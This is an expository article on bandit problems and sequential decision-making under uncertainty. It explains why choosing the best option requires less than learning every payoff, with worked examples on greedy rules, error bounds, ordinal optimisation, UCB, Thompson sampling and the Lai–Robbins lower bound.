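# Finding the best option without learning the payoff function

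## Choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown

In each round of a bandit problem, a chooser picks one of several options and receives a payoff that depends partly on the option and partly on chance. The chooser does not know the average payoff of any option in advance and wants the largest total payoff over all rounds. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of them must decide which lever to pull next. A clinic choosing between two treatments for a stream of patients faces the same problem, as does a shop choosing a price.

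In each round, the chooser sees only the payoff of the option picked. A shop that charges £10 learns how many people buy at £10 but learns nothing directly about demand at £12. Sobel (2000), in *Economists' Models of Learning*, notes that information is valuable because it improves later choices, but the chooser can get it only by using an option that may turn out to be poor.

An old example from economics suggests that a chooser can choose well without first finding out what every option pays. *The ignorant monopolist redux*, a paper on learning about demand, recounts the example, which Clower described in 1959. A monopolist who does not know the demand for the product adjusts price and output step by step until profit reaches its peak, and ends up knowing how demand behaves only near that price.

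The statistical study of such problems took shape in the early 1950s. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) considers how a player should divide tosses between two coins of unknown bias when each head earns a dollar. *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1952) gives a method for approaching the peak of an unknown curve using noisy measurements. Michael Rothschild introduced the bandit problem to economists in 1974, with a proof that a seller who plans optimally may still never fully learn demand.

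### The vocabulary

The payoff function gives the true average payoff of each option. Bandit theorists call an option an arm, and researchers in control or reinforcement learning call it an action. The maximiser is the option with the highest true average payoff. A payoff estimate is the chooser's current figure for an option's average payoff, and it may be badly wrong.

A chooser who always takes the option with the highest current estimate follows the greedy rule. Exploration means choosing an option for what it will teach, at some expected cost in present payoff. Regret measures what the chooser has lost overall by not having picked the maximiser every time. If $\mu^*$ is the maximiser's true average payoff and $\mu(a_t)$ that of the option chosen in round $t$, then regret after $T$ rounds is

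$$T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t).$$

This total grows by the same amount every round if the chooser settles permanently on an inferior option, and stops growing once the chooser finds the best option and stays with it.

Many choosers work from a model. A seller, for instance, might assume that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, fit the line to past sales, and charge the price that would be best if the fitted line were correct. Acting on fitted values as if they were true is called certainty equivalence. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, report that companies that set prices analytically commonly estimate first and optimise afterwards, and point out that this practice ignores how the current price affects what the company learns about demand.

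Such a seller's beliefs may settle without reaching the truth, however long the process runs. This is called incomplete learning. Some authors use the term only when the chooser also misses the best option, but here it also covers cases in which the chooser finds it.

The present value of a payoff one round away is that payoff multiplied by the discount factor, a number below one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 ten rounds from now is worth about 0.35 today, and an improvement of 0.1 in every round from now on is worth only 1 in total. A chooser with this discount factor will not give up much payoff to discover such an improvement.

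### Two options, one trial each

Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.5. A success has a payoff of 1 and a failure has a payoff of 0, so these probabilities are also the true average payoffs, and A is the better option. The chooser knows none of this. The chooser tries each option once, estimates each option's true average payoff from its average so far, and then follows the greedy rule, breaking ties with a fair coin.

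With probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, A succeeds and B fails. The estimates are now 1 for A and 0 for B, so the chooser picks A. A's average will fall as failures come in, but its first success keeps it above 0, so the chooser never tries B again. A's estimate drifts towards 0.6, while B's stays at 0 although the true value is 0.5. The chooser still picks the better option in every round from the third onwards.

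With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, A fails on its first trial and B succeeds on its first. The chooser then picks B forever. Its estimate for B drifts towards 0.5, while its estimate for A stays at 0, even though A's true success rate is 0.6. On average, the chooser gets about 100 fewer successes in every thousand rounds than it would by always picking A.

If both first trials succeed or both fail, the chooser may switch back and forth for a while before settling.

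| First trial of A | First trial of B | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | failure | 0.30 | A for ever |
| failure | success | 0.20 | B for ever |
| success | success | 0.30 | one option for ever after some switching; A with probability at least 5/9 |
| failure | failure | 0.20 | whichever option succeeds first, for ever; A with probability 6/11 |

The figure of 6/11 follows from the coin toss. While both averages are 0, the chooser tries the options equally often, so the chances that the first success comes from A or from B are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.5. After its first success, A has one more success than failures. The chance that its failures ever overtake its successes is (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9, which leaves a chance of 5/9 that they never do. In that case A's average never falls below one half. B's average is certain to fall below one half if the chooser keeps trying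 B, and the chooser then leaves B for good. Adding up the rows gives a chance of between 29 and 43 per cent that the chooser ends on B.

Bandit theorists know this example well, but they usually describe only the case in which the greedy rule loses. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) both use that case, in which the better option fails once and the chooser never tries it again, to show why the greedy rule has a bad reputation. The winning case works in the same way. One unlucky trial fixes an option's estimate at 0, and this does harm only if that option is the better one. Overestimates tend to correct themselves, because the greedy rule leads the chooser to try an overrated option more often, and those trials lower the estimate.

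More trials at the start help, but less than one might hope. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise to prove that, when the initial sample is too small to tell two options apart reliably, a greedy chooser never returns to the better one with a probability at least proportional to the gap between their true payoffs. A little foresight doesn't solve the problem either. Banihashem and colleagues study a sequence of people who each make a few choices, see everyone's earlier results, and may explore for their own later benefit. They find that, in essentially every version of their model, the group still has a positive probability of giving up on the better option.

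The freezing depends on the fact that trials of B give no information about A. If the chooser knew beforehand that the two success rates add up to 1.1, a long run on B would bring the estimate for B near 0.5 and therefore the estimate for A near 0.6, and the chooser would move to A. Slivkins and colleagues give two options whose success rates have a known sum as a case in which the greedy rule succeeds.

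### Three different things to learn

"Learning the payoffs" can mean learning the whole payoff function, which option has the highest payoff, or how high that payoff is. These goals require different trials.

Learning the whole payoff function means estimating every option's average payoff. *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2026) studies a learner with a fixed number of trials who wants to make the least accurate of these estimates as accurate as possible. It measures each estimate's error by $\sigma^2/n$, the variance of the option's payoffs divided by the number of times the learner has tried it. The ideal division gives each option trials in proportion to its variance. A's variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and B's is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so out of 1,000 trials A should get about 490 and B about 510. B gets more trials despite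 its lower average payoff because the division depends only on variance. This division produces about 51 fewer successes on average than trying A every time, and that shortfall is its regret.

Someone who only wants to know which option is best can be much less thorough. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) treats this as a goal in its own right, in which the learner needs a quick answer that is probably correct, and it doesn't matter how many trials go to bad options. The learner needs the order of the averages but can tolerate large errors in their size. If the true averages of A and B are 0.6 and 0.5, estimates of 0.8 and 0.7 still put A first, while the more accurate estimates of 0.54 and 0.56 wrongly put B first. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) compares this task with keeping regret low and treats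 the two as separate problems with different best methods.

A learner can know which option is best and still have a poor estimate of what it pays. The obvious estimate, the highest average so far, is too high on average because it tends to belong to an option that has been lucky. In the example, after one trial of each option, the higher average is 1 unless both trials fail, so its expected value is 0.8, while the true maximum is 0.6. *HAVER* (Nguyen, Barrett and Jun, 2024) proposes pooling the results of several options whose averages are close to the top. This can make the best payoff easiest to estimate when several options tie for best, even though the learner then can't single out one as the best. With enough trials of each, the method's error is smaller than the error from averaging the results of a single option known to be among the best.

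Finding the best option and estimating its payoff are also separate problems when the options form a continuum, such as every possible price or every dose of a drug. Mokkadem and Pelletier (2007), in *A companion for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Blum stochastic approximation algorithm*, noted that Kiefer and Wolfowitz's scheme approximates the location of the peak and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried to approximate its height at the same time. They added a way to estimate the height with an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in the number of observations $n$. The general rates in *Optimal two-stage procedures for estimating location and size of the maximum* (2013) imply that, for a curve with three degrees of smoothness, the best guaranteed error for the peak's location shrinks only like $n^{-1/3}$. A thousand times as many observations would cut the error in height by a factor of about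 32 and the error in location by a factor of 10. To get the faster rate for height, Mokkadem and Pelletier's method has to take observations at different points from those it uses to find the location.

A chooser who wants a high total payoff doesn't need to pursue any of these goals for its own sake. In Robbins's example, a player with two coins only has to decide which one to toss next. The player doesn't have to reach a final verdict and is "not interested in estimating" the difference between the coins.

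### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that one can choose well without learning the payoffs has three versions, which differ in strength. The chooser may have no payoff estimates, estimates that stay wrong for a long time, or estimates that stay wrong forever. Each version requires its own conditions, and an argument for one does not establish the others.

A method can easily do without estimates, but choosing well without them is harder. Robbins offered a simple rule: after a head keep the same coin, and after a tail switch to the other. The player remembers only the last coin and its result. With A and B, the rule chooses A in 5/9 of rounds in the long run and earns 0.556 per round, barely more than the 0.55 from alternating blindly. Robbins calculated that for the worst pair of coins the rule loses about 17 cents a toss for every dollar a head pays. For this version of the claim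 to hold, then, a method must do more than react to its latest payoff. It must use payoffs to move its choice towards the maximiser and keep it there, as Kiefer and Wolfowitz's scheme does for a curve with a single peak.

Estimates can stay wrong for a long time even under a method that must eventually succeed. Robbins's better rule is greedy except in certain rounds, fixed in advance, when the player has to toss a particular coin regardless of the averages. The forced rounds must never stop, so that both averages approach the truth, but they must become rare, so that the average payoff approaches that of the better coin. Suppose the forced trials of B fall in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and B's average stays below A's throughout. After a million rounds the player has tried B only 19 times. An average over 19 trials of B typically misses the truth by about 0.11, which is more than the difference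 between A and B.

An estimate can stay wrong forever only if the chooser at some point stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. In the lucky case above, this happens to B's estimate of 0. The choice is still right because the error leaves B's estimate below anything A's average will ever reach, but nothing in the greedy rule ensures that the error is harmless. In the unlucky case the chooser sees much the same record, a long and fairly steady run on one option and a single failure on the other. Only another trial of the neglected option could begin to tell the two cases apart, and if the choice was right all along, each such trial lowers the payoff by 0.1 on average.

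## Working out which payoff errors change the choice

A chooser who follows the greedy rule picks the best option exactly when that option has the highest estimated payoff. The other options can be ranked in any order below it, and every estimate can be wrong, including the one for the best option.

In symbols, let $\hat\mu(a)$ be the estimate for option $a$, and let $a^*$ be the maximiser. The choice is right if $\hat\mu(a^*) > \hat\mu(a)$ for every other option $a$. Write $\varepsilon(a) = \hat\mu(a) - \mu(a)$ for the error in an estimate and $\Delta(a) = \mu(a^*) - \mu(a)$ for the gap between an option and the maximiser. The same condition then reads

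$$\varepsilon(a) - \varepsilon(a^*) < \Delta(a) \quad \text{for every other option } a.$$

An error changes the choice only if it raises a rival's estimated payoff, relative to the best option's, by more than the true gap between them. Overestimating the best option or underestimating a rival does no harm, and an error that all the options share cancels out.

Take a shop with four possible prices, and three sets of estimates of the daily profit, in pounds, at each.

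| Price | True average profit | Rough estimates | Inflated estimates | Close estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | 70 | 20 | 270 | 70 |
| £10 | 100 | 180 | 300 | 97 |
| £12 | 96 | 150 | 296 | 99 |
| £14 | 60 | 5 | 260 | 60 |
| Average size of error | | 60 | 200 | 1.5 |
| Price chosen | | £10 | £10 | £12 |
| Loss per day | | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The close estimates are by far the most accurate, but they are the only ones that lead the shop to the wrong price. They underestimate the payoff at £10 by 3 and overestimate the payoff at £12 by 3. Together, these errors shift the difference between the two payoffs by 6, which is enough to reverse the true gap of 4.

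The same reversal occurs when a firm decides which customers should get an offer. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) consider a firm that wants to reach customers whose chance of buying would rise by at least one percentage point if they got the offer. Suppose the true rise for one customer is 3 points. The firm would correctly send the offer if its model predicted 20 points, but would wrongly withhold it if the model predicted 0.5, even though 0.5 is much closer to the true value.

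Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on travel conditions, measured by a number $x$. The least-squares fit describes the costs well overall but puts the switch between routes at $x = 4$ instead of near 1, where it should be. A fit that is worse overall puts the switch in the right place and gives nearly optimal choices. In portfolio experiments, some on real data, *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026) also found that the model that led to the best decisions sometimes had twice the prediction error of the most accurate model.

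*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) points out that accuracy and good decisions don't inherently conflict, and separates the part of a prediction error that affects the decision from the part that doesn't. According to Liu, training a model directly on the quality of its decisions can help when the model is too simple to represent the truth, but a model that can represent the truth may learn faster from ordinary fitting for accuracy. A model that cannot fit everywhere may gain accuracy where the choice is obvious and lose it where the choice is close.

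### What small errors guarantee

A chooser can't check the order condition directly, because that would require knowing the maximiser. But a limit on the errors gives a limit on the loss. Suppose every estimate is within $e$ of the truth, and let $\hat a$ be the option with the highest estimate. Then

$$\mu(a^*) \le \hat\mu(a^*) + e \le \hat\mu(\hat a) + e \le \mu(\hat a) + 2e.$$

The outer steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest estimate. So the loss is at most $2e$ per round. If every other option's payoff is more than $2e$ below the maximiser's, the choice must be right. The factor of 2 can't be reduced. If the shop estimates 98 for both £10 and £12, and each estimate is off by 2, breaking the tie the wrong way loses 4, twice the error.

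*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) states the bound with an extra term for an incomplete search. If the chooser stops at an option whose estimate is within $\delta$ of the highest, the loss is at most $2e + \delta$. A faster search can reduce $\delta$ but not $e$. The paper also states that $e$ must cover every option, including untried ones, and that a small average error on test data doesn't establish this. For example, if 999 of 1,000 options have exact estimates and one poor option's estimate is 50 too high, the average error is only 0.05. The greedy rule will still choose the poor option if that error gives it the highest estimate.

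The proof uses only the errors at the maximiser and at the chosen option. With two options, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* accordingly bounds the loss by the sum of their error margins. With more options, a wide margin on some third option matters only if the chooser picks it. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (2026) applies similar reasoning to plans for fulfilling orders, where each way of fulfilling an order has its own limit on forecast error. Its bound starts with twice the largest of these limits, multiplied by the most that a plan can assign in total. It then adds terms for errors in evaluating the candidate plans and for the chance that the shortlist omits the best plan.

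Small errors guarantee a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the errors are large. The largest of the rough estimates' errors is 80, so the guarantee limits the loss to 160, although even the worst price loses only 40 and the actual loss is zero. For the inflated estimates the limit is 400, and the actual loss is again zero. Since an error shared by every option cancels, one can tighten the limit by replacing $2e$ with the difference between the highest and lowest errors, counting underestimates as negative. The limit for the inflated estimates is then zero. For the rough ones it is still 135, because the calculation uses only the size of the errors and not which options they fall on.

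### Changes that leave the maximiser alone

If the shop's accountant forgets the rent, which is the same at every price, all the profit figures are too high by the same amount and the best price doesn't change. Reporting profits in another currency multiplies them all by a positive number, which doesn't change the best price either. More generally, applying any strictly increasing function to the true averages leaves the best option unchanged. For example, the square roots of the four true profits are 8.4, 10.0, 9.8 and 7.7, so £10 is still the best price.

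The change has to be the same for every option. Forgetting a delivery cost that rises with sales overstates profit most at low prices, which sell more, and could change which price appears best. An increasing function also distorts the sizes of the gaps between payoffs, so a chooser can't use the transformed figures to decide whether another experiment is worth its cost.

When payoffs involve chance, it matters whether they are transformed before or after averaging. Suppose one option always pays 50, and another pays 0 or 120 with equal probability, for an average of 60. Taking the square roots of the averages gives 7.1 and 7.7, so the risky option stays ahead. Taking the square root of each payoff and then averaging gives 7.1 and 5.5, so the risky option falls behind. The square root shrinks large payoffs proportionally more than small ones, so it reduces the value of a gamble more than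 that of a steady payoff.

Adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying every payoff by a positive number preserves the ranking of options, whether it is done before or after averaging. Any other increasing function is curved somewhere, so one can construct a gamble and a sure payoff whose order it reverses when applied before averaging. This can't happen when every option either succeeds or fails, because with only two possible payoffs, any increasing function is equivalent to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer the steady 50, but for that person the square root was the right payoff to average from the start.

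This causes trouble in medicine, where outcomes are often ordered grades with no natural numerical values. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) notes that a treatment's average effect can look substantial under one increasing set of scores and disappear under another. Suppose treatment A brings every patient to the middle of three grades, while treatment B leaves half at the bottom and brings half to the top. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 make the treatments equal, 1, 2 and 10 favour B, and 1, 9 and 10 favour A, so the order of the grades alone doesn't determine which treatment is better on average.

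Liu makes a similar distinction for predictions. If the cost of a decision is proportional to the unknown quantity, the chooser needs to know only that quantity's average. A newsvendor who loses money on each unsold paper and each missed sale needs to know more about demand than its average. When a choice affects which options come later, even adding a constant to the payoff of every step can change the best course by favouring longer ones.

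### Why order comes sooner than size

Someone holding a box in each hand can usually tell which is heavier, even if the difference is slight, but would struggle to say by how much. *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, uses this comparison to introduce ordinal optimisation, a method that looks for good options by rank without first measuring them accurately. The method grew out of computer simulation, where engineers compare designs for factories or communication networks and each accurate measurement takes a long run. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, credit Ho and colleagues with observing in 1992 that the order of the averages becomes clear sooner than their values. Dai proved in *Convergence Properties of Ordinal Comparison* (1996) that in several common kinds of simulation the chance of a wrong selection falls exponentially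 with the length of the run.

Suppose the true average payoffs of two options differ by 0.5, and each trial adds independent normal noise with variance 1. After 50 trials of each, the standard error of each estimate is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.2. The true gap is 2.5 times as large, so the noise has a 0.6 per cent chance of reversing their order. After 200 trials of each, the standard error of each estimate has only halved, to 0.07, but the chance of a wrong ranking has fallen to about 3 in 10 million, because the gap is now 5 times the standard error of the difference.

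In general, with gap $\Delta$ and $n$ trials of each option,

$$P(\text{wrong ranking}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{d}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $d^2$ is the variance of the difference between one payoff from each option, here 2. The width of the gap in standard errors grows only like $\sqrt n$, the same slow rate at which the estimates improve. The tail of the normal curve, however, shrinks roughly like the exponential of minus half the square of that width, and squaring removes the root. For large $n$ the chance of error therefore behaves like $e^{-n\Delta^2/(2d^2)}$, apart from a factor of $1/\sqrt n$. In the example, each additional 37 trials of both options cut it at least tenfold.

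Comparing a probability with the size of an error may seem unfair, and Dai acknowledges that the choice of measure matters. If a correct selection scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the root-mean-square error of that score is the square root of the chance of error. Taking the square root turns a rate of $1/n$ into $1/\sqrt n$, but it only halves the exponent of an exponential rate, so the advantage remains.

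The formula also shows that noise shared by both options doesn't make a wrong choice more likely. An engineer can run two simulated designs with the same random customer arrivals, so that a busy day affects both. If this gives the two payoffs a correlation of 0.5, $d^2$ falls from 2 to 1, and the chance of a wrong ranking after 50 trials falls from 0.6 per cent to 0.02 per cent, even though the individual estimates are no better. Such correlation always helps when the noise is normal, but it can hurt with other kinds of noise. In a counterexample from Dai, it reduces the variance of the difference from 3.37 to 2.89 but also reduces the chance of a correct comparison from 72 to 70 per cent.

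Unlike noise, a bias shared by both options cancels when they are compared, however large it is. Suppose both estimates in the example are too high by 1, and a correction removes the bias but doubles the variance of the noise. After 50 trials, the correction reduces the typical error of each estimate from about 1 to 0.2 but raises the chance of a wrong ranking from 0.6 to about 4 per cent. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) argues that the same can happen when ranking people by how much a treatment would help them, since methods that correct for bias often add noise, and biased scores can produce the better ranking. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) therefore recommends evaluating the accuracy of the estimated sizes separately from the accuracy of their order. The bias cancels only if it is roughly equal across options. If it favours the worse option by more than the gap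 between them, more data make the chooser more certain of the wrong answer.

The exponential rate holds for averages of independent payoffs with light tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme payoff falls at least exponentially with its size. If we know only that the variance of each estimate falls like $1/n$, the chance of error may fall no faster than $1/n$. An additional trial can even lower the chance of ranking two options correctly, though not when the noise is normal. Dai considers two options with averages of 0.8 and 0, where each payoff is 1 above or 1 below its average with equal probability. The chance of ranking them correctly is 75 per cent after one trial of each, 69 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three.

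A more serious difficulty is that the chooser may not know how fast the chance of error is falling. If payoffs have no ceiling, an option that has looked poor in every trial might still yield an enormous payoff once in a million rounds, enough to make it the best on average. Glynn and Juneja prove that a method that limits the chance of error to a chosen level for all light-tailed payoffs without a ceiling needs infinitely many trials on average, even if the chooser knows that the best option leads by some minimum gap. If the chooser knows limits on the payoffs, or on how widely they spread, a method can give the same guarantee with a finite number of trials, which grows only with the logarithm of the confidence required. Rules for dividing trials among options make use of this slow growth, and Li and Gao (2022) derive convergence rates for two of them in *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal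 Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms*.

### Near-ties and smooth peaks

Because the formula squares the gap, a gap one tenth as wide requires a hundred times as many trials. Reaching a 0.6 per cent chance of error takes 50 trials of each option when the gap is 0.5, and 5,000 when it is 0.05. But choosing the worse option also loses less when the gap is small. In the table, the noise variance is still 1 and each option gets 200 trials. The last column multiplies the chance of choosing the worse option by the resulting loss.

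| Gap | Chance of wrong ranking | Average loss per round afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 in 10 million | below 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 46% | 0.005 |

The average loss is greatest for a gap of about 0.075, where it reaches 0.017. When the gap is much wider, the chooser rarely picks the wrong option, and when it is much narrower, a wrong choice loses very little. For other numbers of trials, the greatest average loss is about $0.24/\sqrt n$. So the average loss falls exponentially with $n$ for any fixed gap, but the worst-case loss, which matters to a cautious chooser who doesn't know the gap, falls only as $1/\sqrt n$.

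With many options, near-ties can make finding the very best one hopeless. *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* suggests a spreadsheet test in which you list 200 designs with true scores of 1 to 200, where lower is better, add a random number between 0 and 100 to each, and sort. The design that appears best is actually the best only about one time in eight. Yet the 12 that appear best include, on average, about five of the actual best 12, while 12 picked at random would include fewer than one. Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, recommend selecting such a group and examining it more closely. They add that a high rank doesn't guarantee a good payoff. If a few options are far better than all the rest, an option in the top 1 per cent may still be a poor choice.

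Someone who faces many different decisions can also lose much less on average than the $2e$ bound, because a small error changes the choice only near a tie. Suppose the true difference between two options is spread evenly between −1 and 1 across decisions, and the chooser always overestimates it by 0.1. The error changes the choice only when the true difference is between −0.1 and 0. This happens in 5 per cent of decisions, and those mistakes lose 0.05 on average, so the average loss over all decisions is 0.0025. Doubling the error quadruples that loss. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove a general version of this result for planning problems with linear costs. A small error causes a loss only when a decision is near a tie and the error favours the wrong option. Both the chance of this and the resulting loss are proportional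 to the error, so the average loss is proportional to its square. In simulations with three shapes of planning problem, they found that the average loss grew as the error raised to a power between 1.98 and 2.02, against a predicted 2. The result requires decisions to be spread smoothly around the ties. If they cluster there, the average loss can be larger.

When options lie on a continuum, as prices do, the best option nearly ties with its neighbours, because the payoff function is almost flat around a smooth peak. If a shop with no costs sells $100 - 5p$ units at price $p$, its revenue is $100p - 5p^2$, which peaks at £500 when the price is £10. Charging £11 loses £5 and charging £12 loses £20, so doubling the distance from the peak quadruples the loss. For any smooth peak $x^*$ with curvature $k$, the loss from choosing a nearby $x$ is approximately $\tfrac{k}{2}(x - x^*)^2$.

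Near a smooth peak, the loss grows with the square of the error in location, so the slow rate for locating the peak does less harm than it suggests. In the earlier example of a smooth curve, the observations that cut the error in location by a factor of only 10 cut the loss from choosing that location by a factor of 100. The loss also shrinks faster than the error in estimating the peak's height, so the chooser's payoff approaches the best possible payoff faster than the chooser can learn what that payoff is. With a sharp peak, a small error in location can cause a large loss. If every customer will pay up to £10 and no more, a shop that charges £10.01 sells nothing.

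## Dividing trials among a fixed set of options

When a trial of one option gives no information about the others, a greedy chooser can abandon the best option after one bad result. To avoid this, the chooser has to go back to options that look inferior, often enough to catch a mistake but not so often that it wastes too many trials on options that really are inferior.

### Rules for choosing the next trial

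The simplest remedy is to explore on a schedule. Robbins fixed the exploratory rounds in advance, while Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010), in *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink*, describe a version that chooses them at random. In round $n$, the chooser takes the option with the highest average payoff, except that with probability $\varepsilon_n$ it picks one of the others at random. $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks towards zero, but must not do so too fast. If it is $1/n^2$, the chooser explores fewer than two times on average, however long the process runs, and can stay on the wrong option forever. If it is $1/n$, the chooser never stops exploring, and does so about 10 times in the first 10,000 rounds and 14 times in the first million.

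A schedule ignores what the trials have shown. An option that has failed 50 times in a row gets as many exploratory rounds as a close rival. A chooser who uses upper confidence bounds instead gives each option the benefit of the doubt, and more of it when the record is short. In UCB1, a version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002 for payoffs between 0 and 1, the chooser tries every option once and then, in each round $t$, picks the option with the highest value of

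$$\hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}},$$

where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the option's average so far and $n(a)$ is the number of times the chooser has tried it. The second term is a margin for error. It narrows with each trial of the option and widens slowly while the chooser is trying something else, so no option stays neglected forever.

The greedy rule never recovers from an unlucky start in which A fails once and B succeeds once. With upper bounds, the same start gives A 1.48 and B 2.48 in round 3, so the chooser takes B. Even if B never fails, A has the higher bound by round 7, at 1.97 against 1.88, and gets another trial. In the long run, if both averages stay near the true rates of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the two bounds are about equal when B has had about 880 of the first 10,000 trials.

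Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses chance instead of a margin. The chooser starts with a probability distribution for each option's payoff and updates it after every trial. In each round the chooser draws one value at random from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. The chooser therefore picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the record. If the chooser at first considers all success rates equally likely, then after the unlucky start A still has a one in six chance of being better than B, so the chooser tries A in the next round with that probability.

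Under both rules, the chooser keeps trying every option that could plausibly be the best and spends few trials on clearly inferior ones. However, Russo and Van Roy (2014) point out in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* that an option that can't be the best may still be the most informative. Suppose that one of 100 numbered options always pays 1 and the other 99 pay nothing. An extra option pays $1/(2k)$, where $k$ is the number of the winning option, so a payoff of 1/14 means that option 7 is the winner. A chooser using upper confidence bounds or Thompson sampling never takes the extra option, because it pays at most 1/2. The chooser instead tries the numbered options one by one and fails about 50 times on average before finding the winner. A single trial of the extra option identifies the winner and gives up less than 1 in payoff.

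Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, compares what a trial is likely to cost with what it is likely to reveal about which option is best. The chooser looks for the set of probabilities $\pi$ for picking each option that makes

$$\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)}$$

as small as possible. Here $\Delta_t(\pi)$ is the payoff the chooser expects to lose in this round by comparison with the best option. The denominator $g_t(\pi)$ is the expected fall in the chooser's uncertainty about which option is best, measured by entropy. The chooser then picks an option at random with these probabilities, observes the payoff, updates the beliefs and repeats the calculation. The solution never needs to mix more than two options.

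Russo and Van Roy's method gives weight to information about payoffs only if it bears on which option is best. Suppose a shop can display any selection of 100 products, and a customer always takes their favourite of those on display. The shop can tell that displaying everything is best without knowing the customer's tastes. Russo and Van Roy compare their method with one that rewards information about the whole payoff function. Say the customer's favourite is worth 1 to the shop, the second choice 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Under the alternative method, the shop displays everything once, then removes the favourite to discover the second choice, then removes both to discover the third. If the method values each natural unit of information at 0.2, the shop continues until round 10, giving up a total payoff of about 7 to learn things that don't affect which display is best.

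A trial can also be worth running even if its result alone would not change the next choice. Suppose a standard treatment has a success rate of 0.5. A new treatment's success rate is 0.75 with probability 0.2 and 0.25 with probability 0.8. One success would raise the new treatment's expected success rate from 0.35 to 0.46, which is still below 0.5. Under the knowledge gradient rule, a trial's value is only how much it would improve the next decision, so a chooser who follows the rule never tries the new treatment. Information-directed sampling always gives the new treatment some chance of a trial, because several successes together could show that it is better.

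The chooser must start with beliefs about the payoffs, and the calculation can be slow when there are many options. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations of standard bandit problems, the method did better than both upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling, which already do well on those problems.

### How many trials the worse option needs

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how rarely a chooser can try an inferior option. It applies to any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of the number of rounds, whatever the true payoffs turn out to be. For options that either succeed or fail, with A better than B, the average number of trials of B in $T$ rounds must eventually reach about

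$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_B, \mu_A)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$, measures the average evidence that one trial of an option with success rate $p$ provides against the hypothesis that its rate is $q$. If B has a success rate of 0.5 and the better option has a rate of 0.6, the divergence is $\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.6) = 0.0204$. Since $\ln 10{,}000$ is 9.21, the formula implies about 450 trials of B in 10,000 rounds, which would yield about 45 fewer successes on average than always choosing the better option.

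The argument compares the true problem with one in which A's rate is still 0.6 but B's is slightly above 0.6. Suppose the chooser gives up on B after $n$ trials with about half successes. Such results are less likely in the second problem by a factor of roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(0.5,\,0.6)}$, but they can still occur. A chooser who gives up on B in that problem loses payoff in every remaining round. For regret to be low in the second problem too, the chance of this mistake must be at most about $1/T$, so $n$ must be at least about $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.6)$.

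The bound is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the number of trials compares with $\ln T$ as $T$ grows without limit, and it may not hold for a particular $T$. For 100 rounds the formula gives 226 trials of B, which is impossible. The figure of 450 is therefore roughly how many times a good rule tries B in 10,000 rounds, rather than a strict minimum. *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (Yang, Tan and Jin, 2024) lists Thompson sampling and KL-UCB among the rules that match the bound in the long run. KL-UCB is a form of upper confidence bounds whose margins use the same divergence. The margins in UCB1 are wider than they need to be, so it leads to about twice as many trials of B.

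With 450 trials, the estimate for B has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/450}$, or 0.024. The estimate for A, with the other 9,550 trials, has a standard error of 0.005. The estimate for B then improves slowly, because each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds only about 113 trials of B. Halving its standard error requires four times as many trials, which the chooser would reach only after $10^{16}$ rounds.

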